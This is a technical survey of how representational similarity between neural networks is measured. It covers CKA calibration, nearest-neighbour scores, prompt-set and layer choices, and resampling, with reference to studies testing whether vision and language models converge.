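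The correlation of 0.86 for the uncalibrated CKA scores is compatible with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw, because a correlation measures how consistently scores rise, not how much.

Calibration weakens the claim that vision and language models become more similar as language models improve, but it does not show that they are unrelated according to CKA. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both CKA and nearest neighbours, most with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow.

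Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, in which models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They found the same pattern with video models, although the nearest-neighbour trend was clear only for the two largest.

Part of their evidence about distances is weak. They computed RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth, which should measure agreement about exact distances between close inputs, and the calibrated scores fell to about zero. But at such a small bandwidth, the kernel is almost zero for any two different inputs, so the raw scores were close to 1 and the test could hardly have detected any agreement. With a bandwidth five times as large, the models agreed more than expected by chance.

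### When inputs come in groups

Permutation calibration assumes exchangeability, which means that if the two models were unrelated, the real matching of rows would be statistically no different from a shuffled one. This assumption can fail when inputs come in groups, as prompts built from templates do.

Suppose a researcher fills ten sentence templates with 100 city names each and gives the 1,000 prompts to two language models. Both models place prompts with the same template close together, but their arrangements within each template are unrelated. An input's ten nearest neighbours then come from the same 99 prompts in both models, so the expected score is 10/99, or 0.10. Ordinary shuffling mixes the templates and gives a chance level of 10/999, or 0.01. The calibrated score would therefore show clear similarity, although the models share only a tendency to group prompts by template. CKA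 can also be close to 1 here if the differences between templates dominate both models' representations.

Shuffling only within each template solves this problem and raises the chance level to 0.10. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles for grouped data. However, the researcher has to know the groups, and ordinary captions don't come with group labels.

The same arithmetic applies to the original experiment. If the 1,024 image-caption pairs fell into 16 groups of 64, such as coats of arms, town halls and portraits, and a vision model and a language model agreed on the groups but on nothing within them, the expected score would be 10/63, or 0.16. This matches the highest score that Huh and colleagues reported. Real groups are uneven and the models probably agree on some finer distinctions, but a score of 0.16 on 1,024 inputs can't rule out that they agree only on broad categories.

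### From a thousand candidates to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the original 1,024 pairs as queries but searching for their neighbours in much larger collections, or galleries. One has a million pairs from Wikipedia and the other has 15 million from LAION, a set of images and captions from the web. With only 1,024 candidates, the nearest neighbour of a car image may be any other car. With millions, the nearest image in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption in a language model can be about the same make.

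The table gives their scores for DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, along with chance levels calculated as k/(n − 1).

| Gallery size | k | Score | Chance level | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | 12,000 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000067 | 15,000 |

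In the gallery of one million, better language models also no longer had clearly higher scores at k = 10.

Koepke and colleagues write that agreement with a gallery of 15 million is about 800 times the chance level, but their score and formula give 12,000 times. The 800 comes from using the chance level for a gallery of one million. The mistake doesn't affect their main argument, which is that identical representations would score 1 at any gallery size, however low the chance level is.

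### How much of the fall comes from keeping k fixed

The fall in the chance level explains very little of the fall in the score. At k = 10, the score fell by 0.127 and the chance level by 0.01, although the ratio of the score to the chance level rose.

Keeping k at 10 also makes the test much stricter as the gallery grows, because ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 candidates but only the closest 0.00007% of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the gallery, so that it always covered the closest 1%, the score stayed stable instead of falling. The trend with language ability also returned in the gallery of one million.

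A fixed k doesn't force scores to collapse as the gallery grows. Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models from the same modality. At k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP, which are trained differently, agreed less. None of these pairs lost more than half its score, while the score between vision and language models fell by a factor of about 50. A larger gallery lowers the score only if the models disagree about the details, as vision and language models evidently do.

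The comparison favours models of the same kind because they receive the same input, whereas a caption leaves out most of what is in an image. Koepke and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini write new captions of about 480 words for the million Wikipedia images. The new captions raised the scores, but scores still fell as the gallery grew. The pattern also held with other vision and language models, and when the researchers reselected the best layers at each gallery size.

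The models may still agree on more than broad categories. If they agreed only on 16 equal groups, the score with 15 million candidates would be about 0.00001. The observed score of 0.008 would correspond to agreement on about 12,000 groups, far more than anyone could detect with 1,024 inputs. This estimate is probably too high, because Koepke and colleagues found that most of the remaining single-neighbour matches were near-duplicates that their filter had missed. The 15 million candidates also come from a different source than the one million, so going from one million to 15 million changes both the size and the kind of data.

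### More than one caption per image

One caption can fit many images, and vice versa. Koepke and colleagues tested how this affects the nearest-neighbour score at k = 10, using a dataset with up to 12 generated images per caption and up to 11 generated captions per image. The score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

This is much weaker evidence against convergence than the results for larger galleries. When 12 images share one caption, an image's ten nearest neighbours can all be other images with that caption. The caption's own neighbours are captions of different images, so the two lists hardly overlap even if the models represent everything in the same way. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as the researchers added images, and RSA stayed between 0.56 and 0.59. Koepke and colleagues accordingly treat the drop as a limitation of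 the nearest-neighbour measure.

They then used CKA and RSA to study what the models share, this time with photographs from ImageNet, a large set of images sorted into classes, and captions of different lengths. CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% as high as CKA between different vision models. For RSA, which gives equal weight to the order of all distances, the figure was only 51% to 58%.

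To explain the gap, the comparison was restricted to the largest principal directions of each representation. RSA between vision and language models was 0.75 with three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Those three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA, so differences in the rest barely affect the CKA score. The smaller directions aren't just noise, since they are similar across two models of the same kind.

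### Newer language models

If models are converging, better language models should keep moving closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 19 language models from the original study, relating each model's benchmark result to its nearest-neighbour score against DINOv2. They then used the line to predict the scores of 36 newer models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and a negative value means the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average score.

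| Benchmark | R², original models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| WikiText (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues for the two benchmarks closest to text prediction, which Huh and colleagues used to measure ability in their main experiment. On the other four benchmarks, newer models score higher without becoming more similar to DINOv2.

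GSM8K has the worst value in the table but is poor evidence against the hypothesis. A straight line already fit the original models badly, and Huh and colleagues had described a sudden rise on this benchmark rather than a linear trend. ARC is stronger evidence because the original models followed the line closely and the newer ones don't.

Further training to follow instructions or to reason could have made the newer models less similar to vision models, but the line also failed for newer models without such training. With calibrated CKA and RSA, it failed on all six benchmarks. All the newer models have published weights and at most 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current systems. The only vision models used were four sizes of DINOv2, and the scores might rise again with larger ones.

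The code for these tests is public in GitHub's *Code for "Back into Plato's Cave"* repository.

### Replies and what remains

Huh and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They wrote that two models can't arrive at the same representation if their inputs contain different information, and that their proof strictly covers only the one-to-one case. On their project page, they give the example of the word "apple", which doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green. They also found that longer captions raised the similarity between language and vision models. A defender can therefore argue that the hypothesis predicts disagreement about details that captions leave out.

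The results with richer captions count against missing information as a full explanation for the gap. Koepke and colleagues confirmed that longer captions increase agreement between language and vision models, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models. Missing information could still explain the rest, since even a very long description is not equivalent to an image. But this explanation makes the convergence hypothesis harder to test, because it could account for almost any shortfall.

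Defenders can better answer the calibration results by pointing out that Huh and colleagues based their case on a nearest-neighbour trend, not on CKA, and that this trend remained after calibration. Gröger and colleagues say that their own hypothesis refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) says the hypothesis "remains an observation" and proves a conditional version of it. If two kinds of data show the same world, and the training pairs in both link the same states of that world, then separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation. Ordinary language models do not learn from such pairs, and the paper suggests this is a reason they match vision models only partly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree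 approximately up to a rotation when compared using their Jacobians (matrices of derivatives). This is a stronger claim than shared neighbours because a rotation preserves every distance, and larger galleries would be a good test of it.

The two re-analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gröger and colleagues describe agreement about the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs as local, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse. Both find that this agreement is well above chance and that it was higher for the better language models in the original study. This result is meaningful because many of the vision models were trained without captions.

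Language and vision models have not converged on a single representation. Models of each kind make consistent fine distinctions, but these distinctions differ between the two kinds, and on most benchmarks the newer language models have stopped getting closer to DINOv2. Nobody has yet enlarged the vision and language models together while using detailed captions and a large gallery, which would be a fairer test of whether the remaining gap closes with scale.

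## How the choice of prompts changes which language models look alike

Two language models may represent everyday sentences very similarly but computer code quite differently. Changing the prompts can therefore change the ranking of which models are most alike, even if the models, layer and similarity measure stay the same.

### Eleven models on two sets of prompts

*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 base models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama, Falcon, GPT-J and OPT. One set of prompts came from Winogrande, which tests common sense by asking which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. The other came from HumanEval, a set of programming problems that each describe a function for the model to write.

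The researchers recorded the last token's activations in the final layer before the output. They compared every pair of models using Procrustes distance, the average cosine similarity after a Procrustes rotation, the difference between the two models' tables of cosine similarities, and the overlap between their lists of nearest neighbours.

The rank correlation between the patterns of similarity between models on Winogrande and HumanEval averaged only 0.34. For example, GPT-J had a typical Procrustes distance from the other models on Winogrande but stood out as dissimilar on HumanEval.

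The measures also gave different results on the same prompts. Their similarity patterns had an average correlation of 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval. On Winogrande, Falcon looked unusual under two of the four measures, while GPT-J and OPT looked unusual under the other two. Changing the measure on Winogrande therefore reordered the pairs about as much as changing the prompts did.

Some change between the two sets is unsurprising, because the models had seen different amounts of code in training. But the sets also differ in size and format. HumanEval has 164 problems and the Winogrande validation set has 1,267 sentences, both fewer than the roughly 4,096 units in a layer. Klabunde and colleagues warn that Procrustes distance can then make models look too similar, and this problem is worse for the smaller set. Every Winogrande prompt also ends with the words "Answer: Option", so the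 models are all about to produce a 1 or a 2. The ranking did not carry over from one set to the other, but the result does not show which of these differences was responsible.

### Sentences that share one property

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, by Wu and Khosla, controls the prompts much more closely. The study covers 16 models: eight encoders such as BERT, two sizes of GPT-2, and six newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral series. The researchers averaged each model's penultimate-layer activations over all tokens and compared the models using RSA. RSA leaves out the comparison of each input with itself, and its average over all possible shuffles of the inputs is exactly zero, so it does not have the small-sample inflation that affects standard CKA.

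Sixteen models make 120 pairs. Of these, 92 include at least one encoder and only 15 consist of two newer models, so averages over all pairs mostly describe older and smaller models.

In one experiment, Wu and Khosla used one language model to write groups of sentences and a second to check them. Each group has an anchor sentence and 50 others that share one property with it, and there are 150 groups for each of five properties. The researchers computed RSA within each group and averaged the results. For comparison, they computed RSA across the 150 anchors, which vary in subject and form.

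| What the sentences share | RSA |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (the anchors) | 0.48 |
| The task or correct response | 0.52 |
| Meaning | 0.50 |
| The surrounding context | 0.46 |
| The relation described, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | 0.33 |

Agreement dropped clearly only when the sentences shared a grammatical form, even though the sentences in every group differ less from each other than the anchors do. Sentences with the same form and different meanings scored 0.33, while sentences with the same meaning and different wording scored 0.50. This may be because the models agree more about differences in wording and form than about differences in content. The groups with a shared form also scored lowest at every layer, and under Procrustes and linear regression.

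### Nearby and distant sentences

Sentences that share a property need not be close together in a model's representation. To study closeness itself, Wu and Khosla took 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections and gave each pair of sentences a weight W. They ranked all the distances in each model, calling the ranks u in one model and v in the other, and computed a weighted correlation:

$$r_W=\frac{\sum W_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u)(v_{ij}-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u)^2\;\sum W_{ij}(v_{ij}-\bar v)^2}}.$$

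The bars mark weighted averages. If every pair has a weight of 1, the measure is ordinary RSA, and the score was about 0.53. The simpler of two versions counts a pair only if one sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models. Its score rose from about 0.10 with k = 50 to about 0.31 with k = 2,000.

These three numbers have different baselines for unrelated models. If two models are unrelated and the ranks are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then with a small k, almost every pair that counts has a rank near 0 in one model and a random rank in the other. The average rank in each model is then 1/4 and the average product is about 0, so the covariance is −1/16. The variance is 1/6 − 1/16 = 5/48, which gives a correlation of −0.6. This assumes that a sentence's neighbours are among the closest pairs overall, which is only roughly true of real text. Still, a local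 score of 0.10 is probably far above chance, and part of the rise to 0.53 comes from the rule for choosing pairs.

The second version avoids this problem. Its weights fall smoothly with distance:

$$W_{ij}=e^{-D^A_{ij}/2\tau}\;e^{-D^B_{ij}/2\tau}.$$

D is the distance in each model, and a small τ gives most of the weight to nearby pairs. Because the weight is a product of one factor per model, unrelated distances stay unrelated after weighting, and the null baseline is about zero. With this weighting, Wu and Khosla again found low scores for small τ and scores close to those from ordinary RSA once τ reached about 0.1. This is better evidence that distances between nearby sentences match less closely across models. The gap may still look larger than it is, because a correlation tends to be lower when the values cover a narrower range.

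Wu and Khosla's result is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding that agreement about nearest neighbours grows as language models improve. Gröger and colleagues compared models of different ability, while Wu and Khosla compared near and distant sentences within the same pairs of models. Local agreement could double from 0.05 to 0.10 as models improve and still be far below a global score of 0.53.

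### Changing what one model reads

A high score on ordinary sentences does not show which properties of those sentences the two models represent similarly. To find out, Wu and Khosla changed the sentences for one of the models.

1. Give model A the original sentences and compute the distance between each pair, i and j.
2. Give model B the original sentences and a changed version of each one. Compute the distance between the original sentence i and the changed sentence j.
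3. Correlate the two tables by rank, leaving out the cases where i and j are the same.

If the change does not affect model B, the score equals the ordinary RSA score. The further the score falls below that value, the more the agreement depended on what changed.

Swapping who did what to whom, rearranging embedded clauses, and reversing the order of two sentences barely affected the score. Changing the logical scope lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18. In one such pair, "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" becomes "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel".

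Wu and Khosla conclude that the shared structure reflects the logic of these sentences as well as their words. But the comparison between the four changes is uneven. "The president advised the doctor" has the same words as "The doctor advised the president", and averaging over tokens removes much of the information about word order. The logical change replaces "nobody" with "a person", so models that respond only to negative words could produce the same drop.

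The researchers point out that the drop is smallest in the first layer and grows through the middle of the network, which counts against an explanation based on individual words alone. However, a middle layer could strongly encode the presence of a negation without encoding what is negated. Replacing "nobody" with "not a single person" would be a useful control because it changes the words but keeps the meaning.

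Completely scrambling the word order does lower the similarity score. On a set of 750 generated sentences, the score was 0.47 when both models were given the originals, 0.44 when one was given paraphrases, and 0.22 when one was given the same words in random order. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences scored nearly as high as intact ones and higher than paraphrases.

In a last experiment, both models read the same altered text. Replacing a single word in a normal sentence left the score at about 0.48. Lists of real words scored 0.38, and sentences with made-up content words scored 0.34. Lists of made-up words, which have neither meaning nor grammar, still scored 0.31, roughly two-thirds of the score for sentences with one word replaced.

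The way Wu and Khosla built the lists may explain part of this. They replaced each word with a made-up one and used the same replacement wherever that word appeared. If two original sentences both contained "dog", their lists of nonwords still shared a string. The lists also differed in length. Two models could agree about which lists are alike by responding to these features, even without a shared understanding of language.

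### Similarity that is already in the inputs

Inputs that are alike before any processing tend to have similar activations even in untrained networks. Two networks can therefore have similar tables of inner products just because both tables resemble the table for the inputs themselves, as the nonword lists illustrate.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random image networks by adding large amounts of noise to the weights of a trained one. On 20 photographs, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images scored 0.95. With so few photographs, bias in the standard CKA estimator probably raised both scores, but it does not explain why the random pair scored higher.

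Their correction removes the part of each network's table that the inputs can predict.

1. Compute a table K⁰ of inner products between the inputs themselves, in this case between the pixels of the images.
2. For each network's table K, find the multiple of K⁰ that fits it best. This is a regression with one coefficient, α = ⟨K⁰, K⟩/⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩, where the brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up.
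3. Subtract αK⁰ from K.
4. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the result and rescale it, because a table of inner products cannot have negative eigenvalues.
5. Compute CKA between the two corrected tables.

Without the fourth step, the result for centred tables has a simple form. Let s be the CKA between the two networks, and let c_X and c_Y be the CKA of each network with the inputs. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{s-c_Xc_Y}{\sqrt{(1-c_X^2)(1-c_Y^2)}}.$$

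The correction uses the formula for a partial correlation. If two networks each score 0.9 with the inputs, they will score 0.81 with each other even if they share nothing else. The correction reduces this 0.81 to 0, and it would reduce a score of 0.90 between the same networks to 0.47.

In the example with 20 photographs, the full correction lowered the random pair's score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. Cui and colleagues then compared each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, either none or 28% of the pairs did so with ordinary CKA, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks, and all of them did with corrected CKA. From the fifth block on,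 no more than 4% did with either version.

The correction also reversed a result for text. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected training to change the model more when the language was less like English. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to the original was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with corrected CKA. Both correlations are based on only four languages.

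Pixels are an obvious basis for comparing images, but applying the method to language models requires choosing how to measure the similarity of two prompts. The measure could be shared words, similar length or similar token embeddings (the vectors that a model looks up before its first layer). The correction removes only the similarity that the chosen table captures. It also assumes that inputs affect the network's table linearly, which is less plausible in deep layers.

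Researchers may also disagree about whether input similarity is a confounder, because two networks that both preserve the structure of their inputs do have something in common. Correcting for input similarity makes sense when measuring what training added, but less sense when testing whether one network's activations could replace the other's.

### Choosing inputs to raise or lower the score

Broad categories can dominate a score in the same way. Re-Align, a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, held a challenge in which participants tried to exploit this. In one track, they chose 1,000 images to minimize the average CKA among about 141 vision models. In the other, they tried to pick the 20 models that would have the highest average CKA on a hidden set of images.

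The winning choice of images, described in *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, consisted entirely of dogs and wild relatives such as wolves. The team split each representation X into M, the average activation for an image's category, and W, each image's deviation from that average. The centred table of inner products is then

$$K_c=H\left(MM^{\top}+MW^{\top}+WM^{\top}+WW^{\top}\right)H.$$

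If the images include dogs, cars and furniture, the term MMᵀ dominates, and it is similar across nearly all competent image models. If the images all come from one category, every row of M is the same, so centring removes M and leaves only WWᵀ, which describes differences within the category.

The dog images brought the average CKA down to 0.446. It is unknown how much of this drop came from using only dogs, because the team also searched through thousands of dog images for a combination that produced low scores on 25 test models, and it did not report a score for randomly chosen dogs. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a talk about the winning entries, describes the restriction to dogs as removing the categorical signal entirely. That seems too strong, because the candidate images came from 118 breeds that ImageNet labels as separate classes.

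*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) shows a similar effect for vision and language models. Replacing every caption with a similar one preserved most of the margin in CKA, although human annotators judged most of the new captions wrong for their images. Such a score mainly reflects agreement about the kind of scene an image shows.

Rankings can also reverse in the model-selection track. *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* reports the average CKA of several sets of 20 models on three image datasets, including Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

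| Set of 20 models | Imagenette | CIFAR-100 | Hidden images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed architectures, chosen to score high on Imagenette | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Vision transformers, chosen by hand | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Mostly convolutional networks, many with built-in blurring | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The set of models that scored highest on Imagenette scored lowest on the hidden images. Some drop was likely, because the team had picked these models for their Imagenette scores, and scores on 500 images depend partly on chance. But the vision transformers, which the team had chosen by hand, also moved from last place to second.

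*Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports that the winning set of models, which scored 0.759 on the hidden images, had scored lower than a rival set in one of the team's two preliminary tests and higher in the other. A study of language models that relies on a single set of prompts could just as easily pick the wrong pair as the most similar, because the ranking may change with the prompts.

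### Measuring whether similarities carry over

The 2023 comparison of language models used two prompt sets, which allow only one comparison between datasets. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) developed a more systematic test with 64 vision models and 23 image sets.

1. On each dataset, compute CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models. This gives a list of 2,016 scores per dataset.
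2. Correlate the lists for two datasets. A high correlation means that the pairs that are most similar on one dataset are also the most similar on the other, even if all the scores are lower.
3. Repeat this for all 253 pairs of datasets and look at the spread of the correlations.
4. Repeat the analysis for subsets of models, such as those with the same training objective.

The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The order of the pairs was therefore fairly consistent across datasets, although the scores themselves often were not. Results from aircraft photographs and medical images agreed least with those from the other datasets.

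The training objective mattered most. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were the most consistent. Similarities between models trained on labelled images and models trained on images with text were the least consistent. Only models trained on images with text had used the largest datasets, so the objective was partly confounded with the training data. As a check, Ciernik and colleagues compared six models covering three objectives and two architectures, and self-supervised models again gave the most consistent results.

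The difference between 0.756 and 0.34 does not establish that similarities are less stable among language models than among vision models. The vision study used a different measure and up to 10,000 images per dataset. Its models were also so varied that some pairs were bound to be much more alike than others, which makes the order of the pairs more likely to match across datasets. Running the same test on a few dozen language models and 20 sets of prompts would give a fairer comparison.

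### Specifying a probe set and resampling prompts

Readers can judge how far a score generalises only if the researchers describe their prompts in enough detail for someone else to rebuild the set. The best way is to publish the prompts. Otherwise, the description should include the source and its version, the filters, the number of prompts, the random seed used to select them, and the exact template, including its last words. It should also record which prompts share a template, topic or source.

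The researchers also need to say which larger population the prompts represent. They can infer little about English sentences in general from an interval calculated for Winogrande questions in one particular format.

The standard way to calculate such an interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws n prompts with replacement from the original n and recomputes the score each time. This causes a problem for scores based on pairs of inputs, because some prompts appear more than once in a sample, and copies of a prompt have identical activations in each network. Debiased CKA leaves out the n diagonal entries to avoid comparing prompts with themselves, but the bootstrap introduces, on average, n − 1 such comparisons off the diagonal.

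Drawing a random half of the prompts without replacement avoids duplicates. It also produces a standard error with no further adjustment, as long as the score behaves roughly like an average over prompts. If one prompt contributes a variance of σ², the variance of a half's score around the full score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{2}{n}-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

which is the variance of the full score itself. A researcher can draw 1,000 halves, take the standard deviation of their scores, and report the full score plus or minus two standard deviations as an approximate 95% interval. For CKA, this requires the debiased estimator, because the standard one would rise just from having half as many prompts.

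In a related check, Ciernik and colleagues drew 500 random sets of 10,000 ImageNet images and found that linear CKA barely changed between them. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images, so local measures like this one may need larger probe sets.

Resampling should be done over prompts, not pairs of prompts. A set of 1,000 prompts has 499,500 pairs, but one odd prompt affects 999 of them, so treating pairs as independent would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

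When prompts come from templates, researchers should usually sample whole templates, drawing half of them and keeping all the prompts made from each. Suppose ten templates produce 100 prompts each, and the contributions of prompts from the same template correlate at 0.1. The variance is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be for independent prompts. The 1,000 prompts therefore give about as much information as 92 independent ones, and the correct interval is 3.3 times as wide as one that assumes independence. Even this interval is rough with only ten templates, and two templates are too few to calculate a useful one.

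The same method works for topics. If every template appears with every topic, the researcher can resample templates and topics separately and report the wider of the two intervals. Wu and Khosla could do this with their data, since their paraphrased sentences come from 20 everyday topics and their sentences with shared properties come in 150 groups per property. Their error bars instead show variation between pairs of models, so they do not indicate how much the scores would change with other sentences. The error bars are probably also too narrow as a guide to other models, because each of the 16 models appears in up to 15 pairs.

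To test whether model A is more similar to B than to C, a researcher should repeatedly select half of the prompts, compute both scores on that half, and record the difference. Much of the variation from unusual prompts cancels out in the difference because they affect both scores.

Resampling would also help to explain the correlation of 0.34 between Winogrande and HumanEval. Suppose the pattern of similarities from a fresh sample of Winogrande questions correlated at 0.6 with the original pattern, and the equivalent figure for HumanEval was 0.5. Even if both sets measured the same similarities, the expected correlation between them would be only √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55. A result of 0.34 would then be much weaker evidence that the choice between common sense and code matters. Klabunde and colleagues released their code and data, so anyone can estimate the two resampling correlations by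 splitting each set of prompts in half.

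## Which layer and which token to compare in a language model

Even when the prompts are fixed, researchers must choose which representation to compare, because a language model produces a vector for every token at the end of every layer. A 100-token prompt therefore gives 3,200 vectors in a 32-layer model. Researchers must also choose where within a layer to record activations. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) records them at 11 sites inside each layer and treats every site as a separate representation.

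In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The first token's activations therefore contain no information about the rest of the prompt, and only the last token's can reflect all of it. Models also use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, so the fifth token of a sentence may be a whole word in one model and part of a word in another. If researchers record activations while the models generate text, the text can change between runs, because models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones.

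### Matching layers across 24 models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared every layer of 24 models with every layer of the others. The models have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. As inputs, they used 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, which is mostly internet news articles. For each text, they recorded the last token's activations at the end of every layer, then computed mutual k-nearest neighbours with k = 10. The chance level is 10/2,047, or about 0.005.

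One of the texts was about an ice-climbing series. Seven of its ten nearest neighbours were the same at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and six were the same at layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma. But layers 10 and 30 of Llama had no neighbours in common. At the earlier layers, the neighbours had little to do with climbing. Many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the last token's representation may have mainly reflected how the texts ended.

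The same pattern appeared across the models. In the table of scores for two models, the highest values ran along the diagonal, from the first layers of both to the last layers of both. For every pair of models, the average score was higher near the diagonal than away from it. Wolfram and Schein checked this against tables they had cut into blocks and reassembled at random, which preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. The largest p-value was 0.005 with five-by-five-layer blocks and 0.015 with ten-by-ten-layer blocks.

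This test is weaker for models of very different depths. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one has m, the "diagonal" pairs layer j of the shallower model with layers j to j + n − m of the deeper one. With 80 and 32 layers, each layer of the shallower model has 49 candidates, and the diagonal covers 61% of the table. The test then shows only that very early layers of one model do not resemble very late layers of the other. The best matches themselves are better evidence, and they stayed fairly close to proportional depth in all pairs.

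The diagonal also depends on the inputs. It was present for film reviews but not for random strings of 100 characters. For the random strings, the early and late layers of all models resembled one another because they grouped strings by their last few characters, while the middle layers differed between models.

### What a fixed layer number compares

REEF, the method for detecting copied models, compares layer 18 of one model with layer 18 of the other. The table shows where that layer lies in some of the models Wolfram and Schein studied.

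| Model | Number of layers | Relative depth of layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | no such layer |
| Gemma-2B | 18 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 43% |
| Falcon-40B | 60 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 23% |

A low similarity score between layer 18 of Gemma-2B and layer 18 of Llama-3.1-70B could simply mean that Gemma is about to produce its next token while Llama is still at an early stage of processing.

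Relative depth is a better default, but it is only approximate. The ice-climbing example pairs layer 10 of Llama, 31% of the way through, with layer 20 of Gemma, 48% of the way through. Strict proportionality would have paired layer 10 with layer 13. The discrepancy is larger between Mistral-7B, with 32 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, with 80. Their early layers correspond almost one to one, and after that many layers of Llama match a few of Mistral's. Relative depth would pair layer 15 of Mistral with layer 37 or 38 of Llama, but the better match is probably close to layer 15. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of all sizes need a similar number of layers to parse their input, though they did not test this explanation.

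Other methods also support a rough correspondence by depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fitted linear maps between models with different numbers of layers and found that layers at the same relative position matched best. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network to predict one model's activations from another's, for 42 ordered pairs of seven models. The network learned how much weight to give each source layer. The resulting maps roughly followed depth, but each target layer was predicted from a band of neighbouring source layers. Restricting the network to one source layer worsened every retrieval measure.

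For models of similar size, recall at rank 1 was 0.83 with the learned map, 0.73 with relative depth and 0.54 with weights based on CKA. The CKA map may have had the lowest recall because it blended good and bad layers almost equally, even if CKA scored the right layers highest. Sudakov and colleagues turned the CKA scores into weights with a softmax, which exponentiates them and makes them sum to one. If the scores are between 0 and 1 and aren't rescaled first, the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest.

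*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports a much narrower correspondence, in which a linear map between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B worked only at the top layers. The study tested the map by checking whether the target model's output head, which turns activations into words, could produce correct answers from the mapped activations. An output head normally takes input only from the final layer, so the result provides little evidence about whether earlier layers have similar representations.

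### Averaging generated text or taking one token

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, tested ways to reduce generated text to one vector. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 captions from Wikipedia and asked it to imagine what each scene would look like. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption, and the researchers recorded its final-layer activations. After capping large values and scaling each vector to length one, they compared these activations with DINOv2's representations of the matching images.

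| How the generated tokens become one vector | Debiased CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| Maximum in each unit | 0.351 | 0.124 |
| Average weighted by attention | 0.293 | 0.098 |
| Best single token | 0.291 | 0.091 |

The last row favors single tokens because the researchers chose the position with the highest score. The average still scored clearly higher on both measures. Different runs produced different texts, but the scores hardly changed. Over five random seeds, the standard deviation averaged about 0.005 and never exceeded 0.01.

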